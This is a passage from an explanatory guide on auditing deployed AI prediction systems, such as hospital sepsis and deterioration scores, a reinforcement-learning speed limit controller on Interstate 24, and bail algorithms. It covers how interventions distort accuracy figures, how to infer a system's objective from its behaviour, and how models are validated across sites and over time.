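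The same review describes a study of a sepsis warning system that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system identified before they received antibiotics, the study compares those whose alerts a clinician confirmed with those whose alerts weren't confirmed. The comparison is informative only after accounting for other differences between the groups, since patients with confirmed alerts may have had clearer symptoms. Patients whose alerts the software suppressed don't make a better comparison group. At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, the system doesn't notify the emergency team about patients who are already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, so those patients aren't comparable to the ones the team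 went to see.

Comparing patients just above and just below an alert threshold can be fairer. If a hospital sends an alert at a score of 60, patients who reach 60 are barely sicker than those who peak at 59, but only the first group sets off an alert. A sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applies this method, regression discontinuity, to the Epic Deterioration Index. Among 9,938 patients at one hospital, the alert and the response to it reduced the risk of needing an emergency team, moving to intensive care or suffering cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The result applies to patients near the threshold and assumes that nothing else changes there. For example, if staff could see the scores and already gave extra attention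 to patients in the high fifties, the method would understate the effect.

Broken road signs provide another kind of natural variation. When a sign fails, the controller may keep logging the limit the sign would have shown. Crashes near broken signs would then show how dangerous the road is when a warning is due but not displayed, provided the fault had nothing to do with the traffic. A storm that cuts the power also makes the road wet, so the auditor should leave out such cases.

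### Judging a score before anyone acts

An auditor can sometimes choose an outcome that happens too soon for the warning to affect it. A driver at 60 mph takes 30 seconds to get from one sign on Interstate 24 to the next, so a sign that has just changed can't have prevented a queue that is already there. Slow traffic has this advantage as a label, and the developers used it for most of their warning rates. But an auditor who uses it is testing whether the system detects queues, and learns little about whether it predicts crashes.

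Hospital doctors often act before the outcome officially occurs. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A score that rises during those seven hours may only reflect the doctors' suspicions.

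Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for an earlier version of the Epic sepsis score. They used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids or a relevant blood test before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time.

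| Scores used | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The score ranked patients well only when it could use information from after the diagnosis. Before the doctors had acted, it did no better than chance. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, so part of its apparent skill came from the doctors' own decisions.

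Some of the drop, however, reflects how little anyone could have known that early. Kamran and colleagues trained a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patients' histories but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third points, while the Epic score's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Because the simple model did barely better than chance that early, it gives little reason to fault the Epic score for the cases it missed, though a better model might have found more.

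Excluding scores produced after the first order avoids crediting the model for the doctors' judgement, but it doesn't account for outcomes that treatment prevented. If early antibiotics keep a patient from ever meeting the definition, an earlier warning about that patient still counts as a false alarm.

### Correcting the figures

If the auditor knows how much the system changed the overall outcome rate, the rest is arithmetic. Let *e* be that change, which is negative if the system prevents harm, and let *w* be the share of cases with a warning. Ansari and colleagues show that

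$$\text{true positive predictive value} = \text{recorded value} - \frac{e}{w}$$

On the invented road, the warnings cut the overall incident rate from 6% to 4%, so *e* is −2 percentage points, and *w* is one half. The corrected rate for warned hours is 4% + 4% = 8%, which matches the true rate without warnings. The corrected sensitivity is 67%, compared with the recorded 50%, because 80 of the 120 incidents that would have happened without warnings were in warned hours. The rate in unwarned hours needs no correction if the system affects people only through its warnings.

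*e* is hard to estimate. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from the treatment's average effect and the change in the share of patients treated. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of patients who take it by an average of ten percentage points, and the share of patients who take it rises from 20% to 40% after a hospital installs the system. The system has lowered the overall rate by 10% × (40% − 20%), or two percentage points. In their simulations, when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value and the recorded positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures were close to the true values.

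Those simulations satisfied the method's assumptions, but a real hospital may not. The auditor needs the true effect of the treatment, which is hard to estimate when doctors treat the sickest patients first. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a monitor that updates every 15 minutes or a road controller that updates every 30 seconds.

Ansari and colleagues warn that a simpler-looking adjustment, adding the treatment to the audit model as an input, can make the problem worse. Because doctors treat sicker patients, the model may associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for the patients whom the treatment has protected.

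The auditor can instead give more weight to ignored alerts for the kinds of patients whose alerts staff rarely ignore. If staff ignore 10% of alerts for patients who look ill and 50% for patients who look well, each ignored alert in the first group stands for ten patients and each in the second for two. According to Feng and colleagues, staff must ignore some alerts in every group, the auditor must estimate the rates correctly, and the data must include whatever made staff respond to one patient and not another. If nurses always respond when a patient looks grey, and nobody records that the patient looked grey, no weighting can correct for the missing information.

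### Bounds when the effect is unknown

When none of these methods is possible, the auditor can still work out how large the effect would have to be to change the verdict. If *r* is the recorded rate after a warning and the warnings prevent a share *q* of incidents, then

$$\text{rate without warnings} = \frac{r}{1-q}$$

On the invented road, *r* is 4%. If warnings never cause incidents and prevent at most 60% of them, the true rate is between 4% and 10%. So the system is at worst no better than random, and may be much better. An operator who claims the true rate is 8% has to argue that the warnings prevent half of all incidents.

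That would be a strong claim to make about speed limit signs. The Interstate 24 developers assumed in their simulations that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though those drivers would also slow the ones behind them. If the signs prevented 14% of crashes, as in the federal summary, a crash rate that would have been 8% without them would appear in the records as 6.9%. The auditor would still see clearly that the system separated dangerous hours from safe ones. The distortion is a much greater threat in hospitals, where an alert can lead directly to an effective treatment.

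Operators often update a system after a trial, and repeating the trial for every version is expensive. Chen (2025) gives conditions under which data from the earlier trial can still bound how much good or harm the new version does. The old outcomes help predict the new ones in cases where both versions give the same recommendation. The result is unknown if the new version gives a recommendation that no one in a similar case received during the trial, and the bounds widen as such cases become more common.

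### Fewer deaths and a less accurate-looking score

In July 2026, *NEJM AI* published a study of the Epic Deterioration Index at RWJBarnabas Health's 11 hospitals, where a score above 60 sends a message to the emergency team's phones. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the results for 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the alerts, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The emergency team went to see patients in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

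This is evidence of benefit, but it would be misleading as evidence about accuracy. An auditor who used death as the outcome would find that a high score had become a weaker sign of danger, because fewer patients with high scores now died. If the outcome were a visit from the emergency team, the index would seem to have become a better predictor, because its own alerts summon the team. Its accuracy may not have changed at all. The 23.1% from before the alerts is the better guide to the danger a high score represents, as long as staff weren't already acting on the scores.

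The evidence of benefit has limits too. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated that the odds of death fell by 18%. That would lower a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, so roughly a quarter of the unadjusted fall may be due to a change in the patients. The adjustment might not capture all of that change. The index uses nursing assessments and vital signs, and if newly trained staff recorded these more often, more patients with only a brief problem might have crossed the threshold, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

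The researchers attribute the result to the whole programme, including staff training and the new way of calling the team. A hospital that bought the index without adopting the rest of the programme could not expect the same result, even if its scores were just as accurate.

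## Interpreting disagreement when the system's objective is unknown

An audit model has an advantage in predicting the outcome it was trained on. An auditor who trains it on crashes fits it only to predict crashes, while the deployed system's developers may also have wanted to avoid delays, or to warn only where a warning would help. If the audit model's estimates are close to the true crash risk given the sensor data, no other system using the same data could rank hours by crash risk much better, even if it did its own job perfectly. If the deployed system predicts crashes less accurately than the audit model, that is therefore weak evidence of a fault until the auditor has considered what else the system might be for.

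### When a high risk isn't worth acting on

Let *p* be the risk of the outcome if nobody acts, *e* the share of the harm that acting prevents, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

$$p\,e\,H > C$$

This is the earlier threshold for a warning with the benefit split into its parts. (*H* now stands for the harm of the outcome, not of a false warning.)

In the hypothetical example below, a crash does 100 units of harm and the delay from a warning does one. Crashes are common in stop-and-go traffic, but a warning has little effect there because drivers are already going slowly. When fast traffic is nearing a hidden queue, crashes are rarer, but a warning prevents most of them.

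| | Stop-and-go traffic | Fast traffic near a hidden queue |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a crash, *p* | 5% | 2% |
| Share of harm prevented, *e* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Expected benefit of a warning, *p·e·H* | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Worth a warning that costs 1? | No | Yes |
| Crashes in 1,000 hours without warnings | 50 | 20 |
| Crashes that 1,000 warnings would prevent | 5 | 12 |
| Net benefit of 1,000 warnings | −500 | +200 |

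A system that warned only in the fast traffic would be right in both cases. But an audit model limited to 1,000 warnings would put them all in the stop-and-go traffic, where it would be credited with catching 50 crashes, compared with the system's 20. The system would look even worse in the records, which would show only eight of those 20 crashes because its warnings would have prevented the rest. If the operator switched to the audit model's choices, seven more crashes would happen.

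The rule implies a risk threshold of *C*/(*eH*), which is 10% in the stop-and-go traffic and about 1.7% in the fast traffic. An auditor who applies one threshold everywhere assumes that *e*, *H* and *C* are the same in every case, which is rarely true. A crash at 70 mph does more harm than one at 20 mph, and a lower speed limit delays more people at rush hour than at midnight.

Operators can estimate *e* by withholding some warnings at random, but few will have enough crashes to estimate it separately for each kind of traffic. Experiments can't determine *H* and *C*, because they depend on how much people value safety compared with time.

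### The objective of the Interstate 24 controller

The AI that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 is unusual because its developers have published its objective. Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, give the reward that each sign's controller received at every step of its training:

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{adaptability}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{safety}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{mobility}}$$

The adaptability term is −10 if traffic at the sign averages 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30. Otherwise it is zero. The safety term depends on the next sign ahead. The controller earns a bonus for a limit that leads smoothly into the next one, such as 50 before 40, and pays a penalty for a limit more than 10 mph higher than the next. The mobility term rises with the actual speed of traffic, *v*, up to 70 mph:

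$$r_{\text{mobility}} = \frac{\exp(v/70)-1}{\exp(1)-1}$$

None of these terms counts crashes. The developers' headline safety result in simulation, a 63.4% improvement over no control, measures how much speed varies between neighbouring sensors, not crashes. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for values that performed well, not by judging how much delay is acceptable to prevent a crash. The deployed controller uses the same three kinds of term, though the developers may have adjusted the numbers before launch.

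An auditor who compared this controller with a crash model would misread some of its choices. Suppose traffic is moving at 68 mph in heavy rain and the next sign shows 70. The crash model might predict a very high crash risk for that hour. But the controller gets the safety bonus only if it shows 70, and a lower limit would also reduce its mobility reward if drivers obeyed. Its inputs are speed, the share of time that vehicles occupy the road at two sensors, and the next sign's limit, so it has no weather data. Under the controller's reward, 70 is the correct choice regardless of the crash risk.

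An auditor can also err in the other direction, by treating every limit of 30 as a prediction of a crash. Inside a long jam, the controller receives a penalty of 2 points after weighting for showing any other limit, four times the most that fast traffic can add in one step. This strongly favors showing 30 for the whole length of the jam, including stretches where traffic is crawling and serious crashes are unlikely. The auditor would wrongly count many of these 30s as false alarms.

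*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* describes fixed rules that change the speed limits an AI chooses before they are posted. The traffic centre wants posted limits to stay close to actual speeds so that staff can easily explain them to drivers. If the AI chooses 30 mph while traffic is moving at 52 mph and the next sign shows 70, the speed-matching rule raises the limit to 60. An auditor who saw only the posted limits would conclude that the AI had detected little danger. At peak hours, this rule set 11.7% of the eastbound limits on signs with the normal maximum. When a sign's limit would be higher than those on both sides, another rule sets it from the neighbouring signs instead of the traffic beside it, so drivers see 30, 50 and 50 instead of 30, 60 and 50.

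Because the reward is public, an auditor can check separately whether the controller follows its reward and whether the reward promotes safety. The logs are enough to answer the first question. For example, the auditor can count how often a sign failed to show 30 while traffic was at or below 35 mph. If the controller follows its reward closely and crashes still cluster in fast, wet traffic under a 70 mph limit, more training on the same reward won't help. The developers would have to change the reward and add weather to the inputs.

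### Omitted payoffs in bail decisions

Most operators don't publish an objective, and human decision-makers can't. Kleinberg and colleagues trained the bail model to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York asks judges to consider. A judge might also care about violent crime, racial disparities, or whether the defendant would lose a job while in jail. These would be omitted payoffs, which are goals or harms that affect the decision but aren't part of the outcome the model predicts. For example, a judge who detained a man likely to return to court might have worried that he would commit a violent crime before then.

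Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes that judges might care about. In one simulation, the model's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

An auditor can use this approach without knowing the judges' priorities. If one set of decisions is better on every listed goal, it is better overall however anyone weighs those goals. An auditor of a road system could make the same argument by showing that the audit model's warnings would have come before more of the crashes and serious injuries than the system's did, while causing no more delay. The argument covers only the listed goals, and it fails if the system does better on any of them.

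### Testing whether any objective could explain the decisions

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether any objective within a broad class would make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate beliefs about risk. The test divides the recorded facts about each defendant into two sets. Those in the first, such as age, may affect how much the judge minds each kind of error. Those in the second, such as earlier missed court dates, may affect only the judge's estimate of risk. The judge may also have noticed things in court that nobody recorded.

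A judge with any objective in this class releases defendants below some level of risk and detains those above it. The level can differ between young and old defendants, but it has to be the same for defendants who match on everything in the first set. Among those defendants, no released group can then have a higher failure rate than any detained group. If *g* stands for a group defined by the second set of facts, the condition is

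$$\max_g\,(\text{failure rate of the released in } g)\;\le\;\min_g\,(\text{highest possible failure rate of the detained in } g)$$

Suppose 40% of released young defendants with long records fail to appear, and at most 30% of detained young defendants with short records would have failed to appear if released. The judge has then misranked the two groups by detaining the one with the lower risk, and no objective in the class can explain this.

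Nobody observes what detained defendants would have done if released, so Rambachan bounds it using the near-random assignment of judges to cases. In a hypothetical example, a strict judge releases 70% of a group and a lenient one releases 90%, and 20% of each judge's released defendants fail to appear. Under the lenient judge, 18% of the whole group is released and fails to appear. Even if the 10% that judge detained would all have failed to appear too, the total can't exceed 28%. The defendants the strict judge released account for 14 of those percentage points, which leaves at most 14 for the 30% the strict judge detained, a failure rate of at most 47%.

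Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in New York City, who decided 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. The records were too detailed to use directly because they divided the defendants in the full sample of 569,256 cases into 134,062 types, with about four cases each. He trained a model on the defendants whom other judges had released and sorted each judge's cases into ten levels of predicted risk. He then checked whether released defendants at the risky end failed more often than detained defendants at the safe end could have. The model's AUC was only about 0.69, but a weak model only makes mistakes harder to find, as in the study of emergency doctors.

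| Facts that may affect the judge's priorities | Judges whose decisions no such objective explains |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Race | 6 of 25 |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 8 of 25 |

These figures are adjusted for the risk of false findings from testing 25 judges at once, and Rambachan treats them as minimums. The eight in the last row look odd, because allowing judges more freedom should make their decisions easier to explain. This is probably because the risk levels were redrawn for each set of facts, which changed the test's power to detect mistakes. Results were similar when new arrests also counted as failures. The journal version, Rambachan (2024), keeps the estimate that at least 20% of judges make such mistakes, as Courthouse News reported.

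The judges' mistakes were mostly about the safest and riskiest defendants, whom they treated as more alike than they were. Rambachan simulated an algorithm that replaced these judges only in such cases, and scored the results on a measure that combines missed court dates with detention. The results were no worse than the judges' own under any weighting of the two, and up to 20% better. Whether replacing the judges in every case improved the results depended on the weighting, and under some weightings the results were up to 25% worse.

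An auditor can use the same reasoning on an AI system. On the first invented road, crashes occurred in 8% of the 200 hours that only the audit model had rated as dangerous, and in 1% of the 200 hours when only the system had warned. If warnings prevent at most half of all crashes, the second figure would have been at most 2% without them. A system that warned above a single level of risk couldn't have left out the 8% hours while including the 2% ones. (If the two groups really were equally risky without warnings, and warnings halved the risk, a split this uneven would arise only about 3% of the time.)

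But the test would wrongly find a mistake in the system that gave no warning in stop-and-go traffic at 5% and warned in fast traffic at 2%. To avoid this, the auditor has to apply the test only among hours that match on everything that could affect *e*, *H* or *C*. The choice of what to match on determines how much the test can show. Rambachan proves that the test can almost never find a mistake if every recorded fact may affect the objective, or if the missing outcomes could take any value. He suggests three ways to justify the choice: earlier research, a legal or moral rule about what ought to matter, or a report of how the result changes as more facts are allowed to matter. For a commercial system, the operator's contract may supply the rule.

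### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the objective

Inverse reinforcement learning methods try to infer a system's objective, expressed as a reward, from its behaviour. This is difficult because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any log.

More realistic rewards have the same problem. Let $Q_t$ be the length of the queue at step *t*, and let *γ*, slightly below 1, be the discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the developers added $Q_t-\gamma Q_{t+1}$ to the reward at every step, so that the controller gained when a queue shrank and lost when it grew. Over a long run, the additions come to

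$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(Q_t-\gamma Q_{t+1}\right) = Q_0$$

because each queue after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total depends only on the queue that was there before the controller did anything, so the best behaviour is the same with or without the addition. One reward seems to be about queues and the other doesn't, and no log of an ideal controller could tell them apart. More data wouldn't help, since the sum comes to the same thing in any traffic.

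An auditor also can't use behaviour alone to separate what a system's developers valued from what the system estimates. Suppose a system warns whenever the true risk exceeds 2%. It may estimate risk correctly and treat the harm a warning prevents as 50 times the harm the warning causes. Or it may estimate every risk at twice its true value and use a ratio of 25. The warnings would be identical, even though only the first system is well calibrated. Rambachan notes that earlier work had shown this for human choices, and his test makes progress only because it assumes that some facts affect risk and nothing else.

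Knowing the reward also doesn't guarantee how the system will behave. Training finds a policy that works well in simulation, but it may not be the best one for a real road. Zhang and colleagues penalized their controller for dropping the speed limit too sharply between signs, but the penalty couldn't rule out such choices, so they added a filter to block them.

### Sorting disagreements by how predictable they are

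An auditor who can't identify the objective can still narrow down the reasons for a disagreement. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) presents a useful approach, developed in a study of a child abuse hotline. The hotline's call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The tools that support them predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home. Removal is an incomplete proxy for danger, because a social worker's visit can help a child who never needs to leave.

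De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one model to predict the workers' decisions and another to predict removals. They then selected the cases in which the first model was almost certain of the decision, for example with a predicted probability above 95% or below 5%. Each case had only one worker, so a confident prediction might have reflected one person's habits. To check, they calculated how each prediction would change if a given worker's past decisions counted for slightly more, and kept only the cases in which the prediction did not depend mainly on one or two workers. In some of these cases, workers consistently judged the risk to be high although the removal model did not predict a high risk. A model trained on the workers' decisions in the cases that were kept and on removals in the rest was significantly more precise for cases of this kind.

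For an audit, the mimic model takes the place of the model of decisions. Combining it with the audit model sorts the cases as follows:

| Mimic model's prediction | Audit model: high risk | Audit model: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| System almost certain to warn | Agreement | Another goal, a fixed rule or a consistent error |
| System almost certain not to warn | Another goal, a fixed rule or a consistent error | Agreement |
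| Uncertain | Unseen information, noise or a poor mimic model | Unseen information, noise or a poor mimic model |

The sorting relies on a point De-Arteaga and colleagues make about human experts. If the recorded data predict a decision almost perfectly, the decision can't depend much on anything unrecorded. So when the system reliably stays silent in a type of hour that the audit model rates as dangerous, its operator can't easily explain the silence by pointing to a camera the auditor didn't know about. This holds only if the mimic model's probabilities are well calibrated. Uncertain predictions from the mimic model don't show that the system uses unrecorded information, because a poor mimic model's predictions will be uncertain even for a system that uses only the recorded inputs.

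Consistency is weaker evidence of being right for software than for people. If forty call workers independently reach the same view, their agreement may reflect real knowledge, though De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that it may also reflect a shared prejudice. A program gives the same answer every time whether or not it is right. Comparing the system's releases is more informative. If a disagreement appears in only one release, a bug is a likely cause, whereas a disagreement that persists through every release is more likely to come from the objective or a fixed rule.

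Information that the audit model lacks can also fail to improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations and who might have learned something useful in court. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An operator who says that the system had extra information should therefore expect the auditor to check whether the system's departures from the audit model turned out well.

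### Equally accurate models that disagree

Equally accurate models can differ on individual cases, as the Florida crash models did, so some disagreements don't reflect different goals or information. Two models that are each right on 900 of 1,000 cases can disagree on as many as 200 of them. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. It can occur even when developers train the same kind of model twice on the same data, because training starts from random values.

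Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, study a different kind of audit, in which an automated check selects which of a model's predictions a human expert should review. A check based on one model can miss errors that a check based on an equally good model would flag. Their method averages the predictions of several models and measures how far the average is from the decision threshold. It also measures how much each model's prediction changes when the case is altered slightly. In tests with language models, this method missed far fewer wrong predictions than a check based on one model, but sent moderately more cases to the experts. A fairly small group of models did nearly as well as a very large group.

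An auditor who has refitted the audit model 20 times can use the same two measurements to find fragile results. Suppose the threshold for a high-risk hour is 10%. An hour whose predictions average 11% across the refits is a poor basis for criticizing the system. So is an hour whose prediction falls from 25% to 6% when the auditor changes a radar speed by 2 mph, which is well within the sensor's error. An hour that stays near 25% under both checks is a much better basis. But Banerjee and colleagues stress that models can agree and still be wrong, and 20 audit models trained on the same faulty label would all repeat its errors.

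The auditor also needs to know how much disagreement is normal. On the first invented road, the system and the audit model disagreed on 400 hours. Suppose the auditor trains a second audit model by another method, and it is as accurate as the first but disagrees with it on 300 hours. Then 400 is not strikingly high, and the auditor should look at which hours the system disagrees with both audit models on instead of reporting the total.

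### Holding the operator to its claim

There is a good case for ignoring the system's objective altogether. A city that buys a system to prevent crashes is entitled to judge it by whether it does. The developers chose the reward, and if it leads the system to miss dangerous hours, they chose badly. On this view, an omitted payoff may explain a failure but doesn't excuse it. Similarly, under New York's bail rule, a judge who detains people for reasons other than the risk of a missed court date may be acting consistently, but isn't following the rule.

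This argument is right about what counts as a fair test, provided the auditor tests the claim the operator made. If the operator said that the system warns above 5% risk, an hour at 8% risk without a warning contradicts that claim, even if a warning would have done little good. If the operator said that the system reduces crashes, the missing warning matters only if a warning would have prevented some. To test that claim, the audit should include *e*, and comparing accuracy alone would be unfair. The audit should count delay against warnings only if the operator said from the start that the system would balance safety against travel time, as the Interstate 24 developers did.

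The objective still matters for deciding what to do about a failed claim. A system that misses wet-weather crashes because of a faulty rain sensor needs a repair, whereas one that misses them because its reward favours fast traffic needs a new reward, and perhaps a public decision about how much delay people will accept.

### Working through a disagreement

When the system and the audit model disagree on a group of cases, an auditor can check five explanations, starting with the easiest to test.

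| Explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Does the disagreement disappear when the auditor uses the system's raw output instead of the final recommendation? |
| Noise | Does it persist when the auditor refits the audit model and slightly changes the inputs? |
| Unseen information | Is the mimic model uncertain about these cases, and does the system's output still help to predict the outcome once the audit model's prediction is known? |
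| Another goal | Do the disagreements occur where a warning would do little good, cost a lot or prevent only minor harm? |
| Error | Do the outcomes favour the audit model under every plausible objective, and can the operator trace the cause, such as a dead sensor? |

Several explanations may be true at once, and ruling out the first four doesn't prove the fifth, since there may be a goal that nobody has thought of. But an operator who proposes a new goal after seeing the results should have to show that it predicts the system's behavior in other cases. If the operator says that the system avoids slowing heavy traffic, then at similar risk the system should have stayed silent in other busy hours and warned in quiet ones. The auditor can test this on data from months that neither side used to form the explanation.

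The last step is to recalculate the verdict under several objectives, which the auditor should register in advance. On the second invented road, the system and the audit model each flagged 400 hours that the other didn't. Suppose also that three of the six incidents in the system's hours were serious, compared with two of the 16 in the audit model's. The audit model's hours were busier, so a warning in one of them would have caused 60 vehicle-hours of delay, compared with 20 in the system's hours.

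| Objective | System's 400 hours | Audit model's 400 hours | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents caught | 6 | 16 | Audit model |
| Incidents caught, with a serious one counting as ten | 33 | 34 | About equal |
| Incidents prevented, if warnings always prevent 20% | 1.5 | 3.2 | Audit model |
| Incidents prevented, if warnings prevent 60% in the system's hours and 20% in the others | 9 | 3.2 | System |
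| Vehicle-hours of delay per incident prevented, if warnings always prevent 20% | 5,300 | 7,500 | System |

The figures for incidents prevented include the earlier correction for warnings that changed the outcome. For example, if warnings prevent 60% of incidents in the system's hours, the six incidents recorded in those hours would have been 15 without warnings.

From these numbers, the auditor can report that the audit model found more incidents, but not that its warnings would have been more useful. If warnings prevent 20% of incidents in the hours the audit model chose, the system's choices prevent more incidents overall as long as warnings prevent at least 35% of incidents in the hours the system chose. The operator could test whether the system's warnings achieve this by withholding some of them at random. If every row had favoured the audit model, the auditor could have criticized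 the system's choices without knowing which of these objectives the system had.

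## Repeating the audit across sites and over time

An audit's result describes one version of a system, in one place, over one period. Hospital warning scores provide the best evidence of how well such a result generalizes, because researchers at many hospitals have tested the same commercial products.

### One sepsis score at many hospitals

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). The 33% it caught was not much better than the 18% that random alerts at the same rate would have caught. The researchers left out stays in which staff could have received the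 alerts, so the alerts can't have changed these outcomes.

Part of the gap between the accuracy Epic claimed and the accuracy researchers found came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition used billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

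*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering over 2.3 million patients at 34 sites.

| Epic model | Studies | Combined AUC | Range across sites | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
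| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| End of life | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

For every model, Patel and colleagues attribute at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. That percentage is high partly because the samples are so large that chance adds little variation. The ranges of results are more informative, although the lowest deterioration figure comes from only 500 patients, all with COVID-19.

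The plausible range for the combined sepsis AUC, 0.61 to 0.70, is for the average hospital. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the range for a single new site. If the 11 sepsis results were a random sample of hospitals, that range would be about 0.50 to 0.80, from useless to good. Even this range is rough, because nine of the results come from one study and the other two come from the same hospital system.

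Some of the variation also comes from researchers' choices. The calculation used 0.62 for the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, but that study also gave 0.87 or 0.47, depending on which scores the researchers counted.

A model's performance can also vary with the patients at each site. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at both hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

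Thresholds carry over even less well than AUCs. With a threshold of 45, the end-of-life model identified 63% of deaths among patients with advanced cancer and 23% among people over 65 in general.

### A new version on the same patients

Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The company pointed to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which found per-stay AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. The reply is fair but incomplete, because more than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

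Subtracting the old AUC of 0.65 from the new figures would overstate the improvement. The four health systems in the newer study kept version 1 running in the background after version 2 took over the alerts, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at these sites, and version 2 did better at every one. But version 1 also did better than it had in most earlier studies, so part of the apparent improvement comes from different patients and methods.

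The comparison still favours version 2 in two ways. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trained version 2 on the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used as their label. Staff also saw version 2's alerts, which may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the definition requires. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests this second effect was small.

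All four health systems had retrained version 2 on their own patients, but their scores still weren't interchangeable. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. The 60% also excludes patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught there to about 42%.

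### Four systems that nobody changed

Hospitals never systematically re-evaluate most of the clinical AI tools they use, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026). *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody changed the systems' models, inputs or thresholds during that time.

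| System | AUC: before deployment, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The calibration slope, like *c* in the earlier regression, is below 1 when differences in predicted log-odds are too large. System A's later slope was 0.71, so a twentyfold difference in predicted odds corresponded to only about an eightfold difference in actual odds.

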